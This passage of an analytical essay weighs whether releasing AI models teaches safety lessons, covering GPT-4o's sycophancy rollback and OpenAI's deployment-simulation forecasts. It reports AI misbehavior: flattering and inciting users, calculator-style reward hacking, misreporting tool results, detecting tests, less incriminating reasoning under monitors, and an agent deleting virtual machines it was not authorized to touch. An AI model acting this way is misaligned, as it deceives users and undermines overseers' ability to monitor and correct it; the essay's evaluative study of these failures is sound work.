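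OpenAI also tested its cap on text length in a pilot that let a small number of customers generate long texts. It found that the cap had made little difference to how often people broke its policies. Its staff came to believe that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

OpenAI had anticipated some of these harms from the start. In 2019, it named spam as a likely misuse of GPT-2. Experience with GPT-3 showed the company that it had underestimated how common some misuse would be. The 2022 post mentions misuse that OpenAI had anticipated but "didn't expect to be so prevalent".

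It is hard to learn in a laboratory how common a misuse will be. Testers can quickly establish that a model can write an advertisement for a fake cure, but they can't easily predict how many customers will ask for one, because that depends on who signs up, what they can sell and how easily they could write it without the model. The standard tests at the time were little help even with simpler questions. OpenAI's staff complained that some measured only one narrow fault, such as gender bias about occupations, while others lumped everything together as toxicity. Some tests used multiple-choice questions to judge a model that people used for writing.

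OpenAI applied several lessons to later models. It saw GPT-3 as an internal research project when it built it, and filtered hateful and abusive text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It put more effort into filtering for the models that followed, using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) it had developed to detect violations of its content policy. It also created new measures of toxic output.

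OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not have gained these insights without real-world deployment. That is plausible for learning how common misuse is, though the evidence has gaps. OpenAI reported "hundreds" of misusers but not the total number of users, so readers can't tell whether misuse was common or rare. The count also includes only people OpenAI caught. An operator posting short, dull messages in support of a false story would look much like an ordinary customer, and could have escaped notice with or without the length cap. In the post, the staff ask what kinds of incident the company might still be failing to detect.

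At least one improvement came from research rather than from watching customers. OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow users' intentions, as research on long-term alignment. Its release showed that customers overwhelmingly preferred it. OpenAI's staff also regarded it as less likely to produce harmful or false text.

### The update that flattered its users

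OpenAI learned much faster from GPT-4o. It had changed the model's personality several times since adding it to ChatGPT in May 2024. It expected the April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it proactively. The updated model was sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model learns to make its answers look preferable to the people who rate them without making the answers better.

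OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Over the next two days it monitored how people used the new version and what they said about it, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. As well as flattering people, ChatGPT was validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. In one case, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* takes from Bloomberg, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder and had asked for them.

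Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with each user's message, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In Collingridge's terms, finding the error took about three days and undoing it took less than two. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Few technologies with that many users have allowed so quick a repair. It was easy because OpenAI still had the old version and could switch everyone back to it, but retiring GPT-4o altogether later proved far harder.

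The cause lay in reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI combines several scores, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept sycophancy in check.

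A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6 if quality carries 80% of the weight, but the flattering one wins by 7.2 to 6.4 if quality carries only 60%. Both scores can be reasonable on their own and still favor flattery when combined. OpenAI said that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the balance toward flattery.

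The update passed OpenAI's checks before launch. Automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, but none that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered people trying to do harm, such as building weapons, and the users here meant no harm. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it.

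The A/B test was unlikely to find the fault, because training had taught the model to win approval and the test measured approval. A larger test of the same design would have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. This matters for premise 1 because an A/B test is already a small release. A developer that releases a model to real users learns only about the things it chooses to measure, unless the users complain.

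Some expert testers at OpenAI said the new version "felt" slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy. The company trusted the favorable numbers over their impressions, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call."

OpenAI then announced several changes to its testing:

- Problems of behavior, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a launch even when the evidence is only an impression and the A/B test looks good.
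- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review before each launch.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

By making these changes, OpenAI in effect admitted that testing could have caught the fault. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", its published rules for the model discouraged it, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not connected that work to the decision about whether to launch.

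One of OpenAI's other lessons does depend on release, because it concerns a change in users that no test of the model would have shown. The company said people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier.

### Crediting release with the lesson

Developers can easily mistake a lesson learned after a release for one learned because of it. A lesson supports premise 1 only if the developer would have missed it after spending the same time and money on private testing. By that standard, GPT-4o's flattery of users is a poor example, because OpenAI's testers had partly noticed it before the release. The misuse of GPT-3 is a much better one.

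It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a fault as obvious in hindsight. Once people know that a model flatters its users, writing a test for flattery is easy. Before release, a developer could run any number of tests and doesn't know which will matter. It is fairer to ask which tests a competent developer would have run at the time. The answer is reasonably clear for sycophancy, because OpenAI already knew about the risk, but much less clear for the medical spam.

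Developers could collect better evidence than they have of what releases teach them. Before each release, testers could list the faults they expect and estimate how common each will be, and the company could later compare the list with what users found. Faults that users found but testers hadn't listed would be a fair measure of what the release had added. If the developer released a model with a fault that testers had listed, that would count against its judgment and be little evidence for the value of release.

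As a rough rule, the examples suggest that private testers can in principle discover facts about a model, such as whether it can write propaganda or tends to flatter. But a developer has to give people access before it can learn facts about users, such as how many want spam or turn to a chatbot with their private troubles. It may not have to give everyone access, since OpenAI learned from a pilot with a few customers that its cap on long texts did little.

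The distinction also matters morally, because developers learn both kinds of lesson from harm to the public. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". The psychologist Gary Marcus called it an excuse to release systems without first testing them properly in isolation. Their criticism is strongest where a private test would have found the fault, because users were then harmed without the developer learning anything more than the test would have shown. It is weaker where the developer needed to learn facts about users, although the developer could still choose how many people to expose.

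Almost all the evidence about these releases comes from the company that made them, which has a commercial interest in concluding that release is necessary. OpenAI has been fairly open about its mistakes. The programmer Simon Willison, who had called its first account of the sycophancy episode "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure. Still, outsiders can't check which warnings the company received or how many incidents it missed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that independent auditors examine a model during a staged release, and that a neutral board choose who gets early access. The board would bring a wider range of uses to light, and auditors would have less reason to fear losing access for unflattering reports. Collingridge wanted affected groups to hold a veto, which auditors would not have, but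 auditors could at least help establish whether a lesson had required a release.

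## How well one model's record predicts the next model's behavior

OpenAI's lessons from GPT-3 and GPT-4o help with later models only if those models misbehave in similar ways. This is premise 2, that a model's record in use is good evidence about its successor. OpenAI had argued for this premise in general terms since 2023, and in 2026 eleven of its researchers measured how well it holds.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new versions of GPT-5, the model family then behind ChatGPT, would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with how often they did after release. When the rate of a type of misbehavior barely changed between versions, the old model's record predicted it better than any of the researchers' forecasts. When a type became much more or much less common, the old record was often badly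 wrong. The researchers' method usually did better in those cases, but it also made one very large error.

### Replaying old conversations

The method is called deployment simulation, and it has five steps.

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations that people had with the predecessor, after software has removed names and other identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation just after one of the user's messages and discard everything that followed, including the predecessor's reply.
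3. The successor, still unreleased, reads the conversation up to the cut and writes its own reply.
4. Another AI model grades each reply for a fixed list of misbehaviors, and an automated search looks for kinds that are not on the list. The share of bad replies in each category is the forecast.
5. If the developer releases the successor, the researchers grade a sample of its real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

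Suppose a user once asked GPT-5.2 to search the web for a train timetable. The researchers delete GPT-5.2's reply and have GPT-5.4 answer the same request. They repeat this with 100,000 conversations. If 20 of the new replies contain a false claim to have searched, the researchers forecast the same rate after GPT-5.4's release.

A model's record consists of what people asked it and how it answered. Deployment simulation keeps the requests but discards the last answer in each conversation. A developer who relies on it assumes that people will keep asking for much the same things, which is a weaker assumption than that the successor will answer as the predecessor did. The method still depends partly on how the predecessor answered, because its replies remain in the earlier part of each conversation.

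Williams and colleagues studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the others. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading. Of the 20 categories of misbehavior, 11 concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine mostly concern deceptive or evasive conduct, such as a model claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. The researchers had 60 forecasts to check, one for each category in each of the three successor models.

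The sample covers only ordinary ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data. It leaves out business accounts, programmers who use the model through the API, OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The results are therefore weak evidence about companies that build products on a model.

### Two simpler forecasts

A forecasting method is worth its cost only if it beats cheaper ones, so the researchers compared theirs with two others.

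The previous-rate baseline is the forecast that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor did in use. If GPT-5.2 gave hateful replies 17.9 times in 100,000, the baseline for GPT-5.4 is the same rate. The forecast relies only on the predecessor's record, with no testing of the new model, which makes it the purest form of premise 2.

The challenging-prompts baseline comes from a test that OpenAI already used in deciding whether to launch a model. The test consists of real conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave, so a model's failure rate on it is far higher than in ordinary use. To turn a test score x into a rate in use q, the researchers fitted a line for each category,

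log q = α log x + β,

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's score to read off its forecast. That means fitting two unknowns to three points, which leaves a lot of room for error. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, for example, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 bad replies per 100,000. The real figure was 11.4.

### Predicting the direction of change

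The easiest thing to forecast is whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues looked at cases where the true rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the cases that the challenging prompts also covered, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

The percentages stand for 12 of 13 cases for the simulation and 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties about extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the test predicted no direction of change. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. The simulation's accuracy over all 20 categories was 84% for changes of this size. For the smaller changes in the categories both methods cover, neither did much better than chance. The simulation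 got 8 of 14 right and the challenging prompts got 9.

Direction is easier to forecast than level partly because of how the researchers made the comparison. They set the successor's simulated rate against the predecessor's simulated rate, so a fixed bias in the simulation affects both numbers and largely cancels. Harassment is an example. The simulation gave 37.6 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, when the true rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both estimates were much too low, but the simulation was right that little had changed. A developer could combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying the old rate in use by the simulated change:

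56.0 × (36.5 / 37.6) = 54.4.

That is much closer to 63.4 than the simulation's own forecast. The method doesn't always work. For sexual content, it gives about 81, while the plain simulation gives 92.1, which is closer to the true rate of 110.2.

Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and true rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because some misbehaviors are a hundred times as common as others whichever model people use, so any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will score well. The rates published for GPT-5.4 alone give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline, which uses no simulation.

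The typical size of the errors is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so for a forecast of 10 cases, the true figure would be between about 7 and 15 roughly half the time. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. An error of 1.5 times is acceptable for some decisions, such as when a company only needs to know whether to expect ten cases or a thousand.

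### No overall gain over the old record

Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction in advance that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than the previous-rate baseline. The results didn't support it. To score a forecast p, they counted the K bad replies among N real ones and calculated

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower the less surprising the outcome is under the forecast. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher.

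They then tested how often chance would produce such a result. If the methods were equally good, each of the 20 category differences could as easily have gone the other way, so they recalculated the result with every possible combination of signs flipped. About two-thirds of the combinations favored the simulation at least as much as the real result did (p = 0.66).

A few common misbehaviors dominate the loss, so the test doesn't show that the methods are equally good. Measured in ten-thousandths, the simulation's loss was 10.0 higher than the old rate's on fabricated facts and 5.7 higher on calculator hacking, but 9.7 lower on lying about tools. The other 17 categories together made a difference of less than one ten-thousandth. If GPT-5.4's rate of fabrication had changed differently, the result could have reversed.

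The simulation was more accurate than the old rate mainly in categories where the true rate changed more. It was closer to the true rate in only three of the nine categories where that rate moved by less than 1.5 times, but in eight of the 11 that changed more (after rounding). The table gives the rates for those 11, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use (the previous-rate forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
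|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
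| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Noting in its reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The first row is the best case for the method. GPT-5.4 misrepresented its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. The old record showed no sign of this increase, but the simulation forecast it almost exactly. A developer with that forecast could have delayed the release or worked on the fault.

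Seven of the 11 misbehaviors became more common, and the simulation's forecast was too low for all of them. For calculator hacking, emotional reliance and delusions, the forecast was even below the old rate, so a developer would have expected these to improve when they got worse. These were the only three categories where the old rate was the better predictor. The simulation did better on the four misbehaviors that became rarer, where its forecast was always closer than the old rate.

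The score of eight out of 11 covers only misbehaviors that changed by 1.5 times, which the researchers could identify only after the release. Beforehand, a developer can see only where the simulation forecasts a big change. On the rounded figures for GPT-5.4, it forecast a change of at least 1.5 times from the old rate in eight categories, and in four of them its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. In the other four, including fabricated facts and harassment, the developer would have done better to assume that nothing would change.

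So the previous rate is a sensible starting point, and a forecast of a large change is a reason to investigate before acting on it. The result for premise 2 is mixed. Most categories of GPT-5.4's misbehavior occurred at rates within a factor of three of GPT-5.2's, but no one could have predicted from the old record which categories would be the exceptions.

### Calculator hacking

The largest miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing what the developers wanted.

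The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1 and could not have been predicted from GPT-5's record, because people had never encountered it in that model. When Williams and colleagues later replayed GPT-5's conversations using GPT-5.1, their automated search found it. They conclude that the search would have caught the fault before release, but call this limited evidence because it is one example of a fairly common behavior and they ran the search after the fact.

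The simulation failed on the same fault with GPT-5.4, forecasting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous-rate baseline forecast 11.0, too low by a factor of about three. The researchers acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

To find out where their errors came from, they ran GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. In that test neither the model nor the users had changed, so any gap between the simulated rate and the true rate had to come from the test setup. The total error is then a product of two parts:

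forecast / true rate = (rate on GPT-5.2's conversations / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / true rate).

The first part measures how much users' requests shifted between the two models, and the second measures how faithfully the test reproduces ChatGPT. Shifts in requests caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the test setup alone must have been wrong by a factor of at least eight (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8.4).

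The problem could plausibly lie there, because calculator hacking depends on a browser, and web pages and search results are hard to reproduce in a test. The researchers suspect that most of the trouble came from running the model through different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed it. If they are right, the method's worst errors come from engineering rather than from a deep limit on prediction.

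The split also bears directly on premise 2. It suggests that people asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as they had asked GPT-5.2, and the method relies on this part of the record. However, for a typical category, the misbehavior rate varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it did from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Whatever the cause, a developer who compares a good month of model A with a bad month of model B can mistake ordinary variation for a difference between the models. The researchers think that using only the most recent conversations might reduce the problem.

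### Whether models can tell a test from real use

A model that recognizes a private test may behave better than it would with customers. Replayed conversations might avoid this problem because they came from real users.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The false alarms on real conversations came largely from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. Williams and colleagues also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests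 for reward hacking.

The contrast is real, but the ordinary tests were easy to spot. They included mathematics competition problems and programming tasks with obvious formats, and the model often relied on those cues. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast a new model sees an older model's replies in the history. When a reader of a forum post of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked what makes a model suspect a test in these simulations, the reply was tool errors and other surprises, such as a file edited since the model last looked at it. Such surprises are common in long, tool-heavy work, where mistakes can be most harmful.

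Results from later models on coding work were less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the company's most capable release until then, describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given earlier models. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning voiced suspicion of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% for the mix of models that did the original work. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap between the simulation and the original work. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.2's, which come from ChatGPT conversations.

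In the cases without signs of test awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than its predecessor. This comparison excludes only awareness that the model puts into words, so it answers only part of the worry. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

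### Forecasts for coding agents

Replaying past work is harder for agents than for ordinary chat, because an agent that writes software may open files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. A developer can't repeat those actions on live systems without risking the damage it hopes to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the systems' responses. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given Codex and asked an AI judge to tell the real record from the simulated one. With simple imitation, the judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating model also had the original record, a copy of the code in its original state, a store of past responses and read-only access to some services.

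OpenAI has used this version of the method before several releases, with some success. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the simulation forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI's staff then used the model, monitoring found increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). It could not find them, so it chose three others and deleted work on them without asking.

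The forecast for Astra went the other way, with 34 serious flags in the 54,218 tasks against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is too large to be due to chance. But the graders read the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, and OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the improvement may therefore come from misbehavior the graders could no longer see. Flags for searching for passwords and other credentials, however, rose.

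OpenAI has been less consistent about the fifth step, the check after release. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gave forecasts for GPT-5.5 and described the method as "still experimental". In July OpenAI wrote that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real record because it had changed the simulation too much since April. It promised to make the comparison a priority for later models. Improving a method is reasonable, but improvements made before the check spoil the comparison, and a developer learns little about how far to trust the next forecast if nobody scores the last one.

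The July forecasts for ChatGPT included no calculator hacking, a figure readers had reason to be cautious about after GPT-5.4. OpenAI did test the new simulation by rerunning GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations, and the median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for deceptive conduct. Several of the errors for deceptive conduct were still too large to be due to chance.

### Who checks the forecasts

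OpenAI is judging its own method here. Its staff designed the simulation, chose the categories, held the data and wrote up the results, and its model graded the replies. The same grader was used for both the forecast and the outcome, so if it fails to recognize some kind of deception, it will miss that deception both before and after release, and the forecast will look accurate.

The researchers took steps to avoid fooling themselves, and they reported results that hurt their case. They publicly registered their forecasts, categories and scoring rules on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI called these new forecasts pre-registered in its announcement, which is accurate only in the sense that the team registered them before seeing the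 outcomes. The March forecasts did not significantly outperform the previous-rate baseline (p = 0.64).

The team made two corrections after seeing the outcomes. The first fixed the challenging-prompts baseline, which made it stronger. The simulation still beat it in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers caution against treating this result as confirmation. The second fixed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which had been copied as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The error had made the previous-rate baseline look less accurate than it was. The simulation had been slightly ahead of that baseline overall (p = 0.20), but fell slightly behind after the correction.

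Outsiders can't repeat the main experiment because only OpenAI has the conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that people agreed to share. They replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of the three successors. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data, and they picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. This accuracy is modest, but the two-year-old chats still carried some information about models that didn't exist when the chats took place. An auditor or a rival laboratory could run this version, though the researchers warn that it may work better for OpenAI's models than for others because the chats were with OpenAI's own models.

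The Decoder's news article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* explains the method clearly and reports the 92% figure. It doesn't mention that the simulation failed to beat the previous-rate baseline overall, and it includes no new test.

### What the results don't cover

Williams and colleagues list several limits of their method. The graders depend on models reasoning openly, which may not last. The method replays a single reply, so it can miss trouble that builds up over a long conversation, although early trials with several replies did not improve the forecasts. It also can't measure misbehavior too rare to turn up in the sample, which OpenAI says means less than about one case in 200,000 messages.

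The most important limit is that all four models came from one family, within about seven months, and did broadly the same job for the same users. The researchers write that their results are no evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden additions to what a model can do. The method replays old conversations, and people seldom keep asking a model for work it can't do, so those conversations contain few examples of that work. If a successor can suddenly run a company's accounts or break into a computer, there will be almost no relevant conversations to replay, and the users who will want these things may not have arrived yet.

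## Whether jumps in capability break the inference

Critics of iterative deployment think the successors that matter most are models that can suddenly do something new, a kind that Williams and colleagues did not test. Premise 2 fails if there is a discontinuity, meaning that a new model differs so much from the last one, or in such a way, that the last one's record is a poor guide to it.

Forecasters usually use "continuous" in a narrower sense. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* gives the view of one writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. The writer borrows a definition from the forecasting group AI Impacts, which calls progress continuous if a new observation fits the trend people would have extrapolated from past data. Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be extremely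 fast. OpenAI's 2025 post treats continuity as good news for safety, so the writer considers whether the company meant slow and gradual progress. The writer rejects that reading because the post also expects AI to begin, within a few years, to create a world "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s". If OpenAI meant only that progress will stay on trend, that is little comfort, because a predictable upheaval can still be dangerous.

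### Four ways the record can mislead

The simplest way the inference can fail is through a jump in measured ability. Suppose model A solves 2% of a set of hard programming problems and model B solves 60%. A's deployment record would include few examples of the work that B can newly do.

An ability can also rise smoothly and cross a threshold of harm. Imagine that breaking into a company's network takes 20 steps in a row, and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right with probability p then succeeds with probability

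p²⁰.

If p is 0.80, the model breaks in about 1% of the time. That rises to 4% at 0.85, 12% at 0.90 and 36% at 0.95. The numbers are invented, but any long chain of steps behaves this way. Each model is only five percentage points better than the last at every step, yet the danger goes from almost unnoticeable to serious within three releases.

Developers can also give a model a new affordance without improving the model itself. An affordance is something the model's surroundings let it do, such as browse the web, spend money or work for days without supervision. When OpenAI's staff used a model for long-running work in 2026, they ran into failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and, before restoring limited access, built new tests and a monitor that follows a whole task instead of single actions. OpenAI explained that a persistent model has more opportunities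 to take unwanted actions. For example, if a model does something unwanted in one action out of 10,000, a person who asks it for a single action will almost never see the fault, but over a task of 5,000 actions, the chance of at least one unwanted action is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%.

A model may behave differently once it is able to resist correction. Earlier models may have cooperated only because they had no better option.

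Of these four breaks, only the jump in measured ability requires uneven progress. An ability can cross a threshold of harm while improving at a constant rate, a developer can add tools to a model at any time, and the ability to resist correction might develop gradually. So even strong evidence that AI improves smoothly answers only part of the objection.

### The case for gradual progress

The best-known argument for smoothness comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that the move from today's AI to systems far beyond human ability will probably be gradual. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and it will already change the world a great deal. As a test, he predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before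 it first doubles within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, output now doubles about every 25 years, or growth of roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, so the change would be obvious.

If progress is gradual, as Christiano expected, people will have time to test AI systems slightly below human level, see how they respond and get governments involved. Sudden progress would require researchers to prepare every safety measure in advance, without trial and error. Christiano's view is close to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, though he held it less firmly than the company does and gave a sudden takeoff about one chance in three.

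The hardest example for Christiano is human evolution. The number of neurons in the brain roughly quadrupled between monkeys and chimpanzees, with unremarkable results, then roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who built spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused ability. AI companies do select for usefulness, so if a trivial change would make a product ten times better, some company will already have made it, and few such unused abilities should remain.

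Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, rejected the inference that similar designs will have similar effects. His reply to the essay opens the transcript of a 2021 debate between him and Christiano. He agreed that there is always a precursor. Physicists in Chicago had an almost critical nuclear pile an hour before they had a critical one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first airplane, but none was just a slower airplane. He also pointed to AlphaGo, a Go program that contained little new technology and still broke the trend in playing strength.

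Christiano's supporters can reply that chess engines improved steadily and that the Industrial Revolution barely alters the long-run graph of British output. Astral Codex Ten compares this exchange of analogies to a tennis match, and neither side seems able to settle the argument this way.

Two points hold whoever is right about takeoff. First, developers can learn from a precursor only if people use it for long enough, and in enough of the ways they will use its successor, for its faults to show, so a pile that is nearly critical for an hour doesn't qualify. Second, Christiano's argument covers only what companies are trying to improve. In his reply about chimpanzees he wrote that "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time". No company optimizes its chatbot for flattery or for hiding what it does. By his reasoning, usefulness should therefore change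 the most smoothly from one model to the next, and unwanted behavior could change much more abruptly. Hacking is an intermediate case, because it draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which companies work very hard to improve.

### Whether sudden abilities are real

Researchers have argued most about jumps in test scores. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models typically do no better than random guessing until they reach a certain size, and then do far better. Examples include multi-step reasoning and some specialized coding tasks. In *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, Wei and Tay (2022) contrasted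 this with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, which has changed predictably with size across more than seven orders of magnitude.

Since a predecessor is often a smaller model, emergence would be bad news for premise 2. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of the jumps came from the way researchers kept score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the mechanism. Let a hidden score z rise gradually with the model's size s,

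z = a log s + b,

and let the test record a pass only when z is above a threshold τ. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, although z has not jumped at all. A test that demands an exactly correct long answer works in much the same way as the network break-in, because one wrong piece spoils the whole. When Schaeffer's group replaced pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones, they found mostly smooth curves. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes, they accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

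Others have since reported jumps that survive a change of score. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested copies of models saved at intervals during training on two sets of exam questions. Besides ordinary accuracy, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities ŷ and the truth y over all C possible answers and averages them over N questions:

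Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)².

All three measures began to improve once the model's loss, its average error in predicting text during training, fell below a certain level. The researchers concluded that continuous scores do not remove the tipping point. This is more encouraging than it sounds, because a developer can track the loss before releasing a model. But nobody knows where the tipping point for a new ability lies until some model has passed it.

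A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that scores still jump on several tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation. It also criticizes the statistic behind the claim that most abilities are not emergent. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the statistic is 8.5 (the total rise of 85 points divided by the median step of 10), which is too low to count as emergence. But the median does not reflect the size of the largest step, which here is 70 points.

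Chance may matter as well. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to do addition that differed only in their random seeds, which set the arbitrary choices made in training. On sums longer than those in training, the models clustered into good and bad performers instead of spreading out evenly, even under a continuous score based on each model's worst error in an answer. If commercial models behave like this, a developer could train the same model twice and get a new ability only once, but a result about addition is weak evidence that they do. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* found several continuous measures changing abruptly together, but its models were small, so the same caution applies.

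*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes another deflationary finding, by Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposedly new abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, a developer might forecast an ability by testing the previous model for these components.

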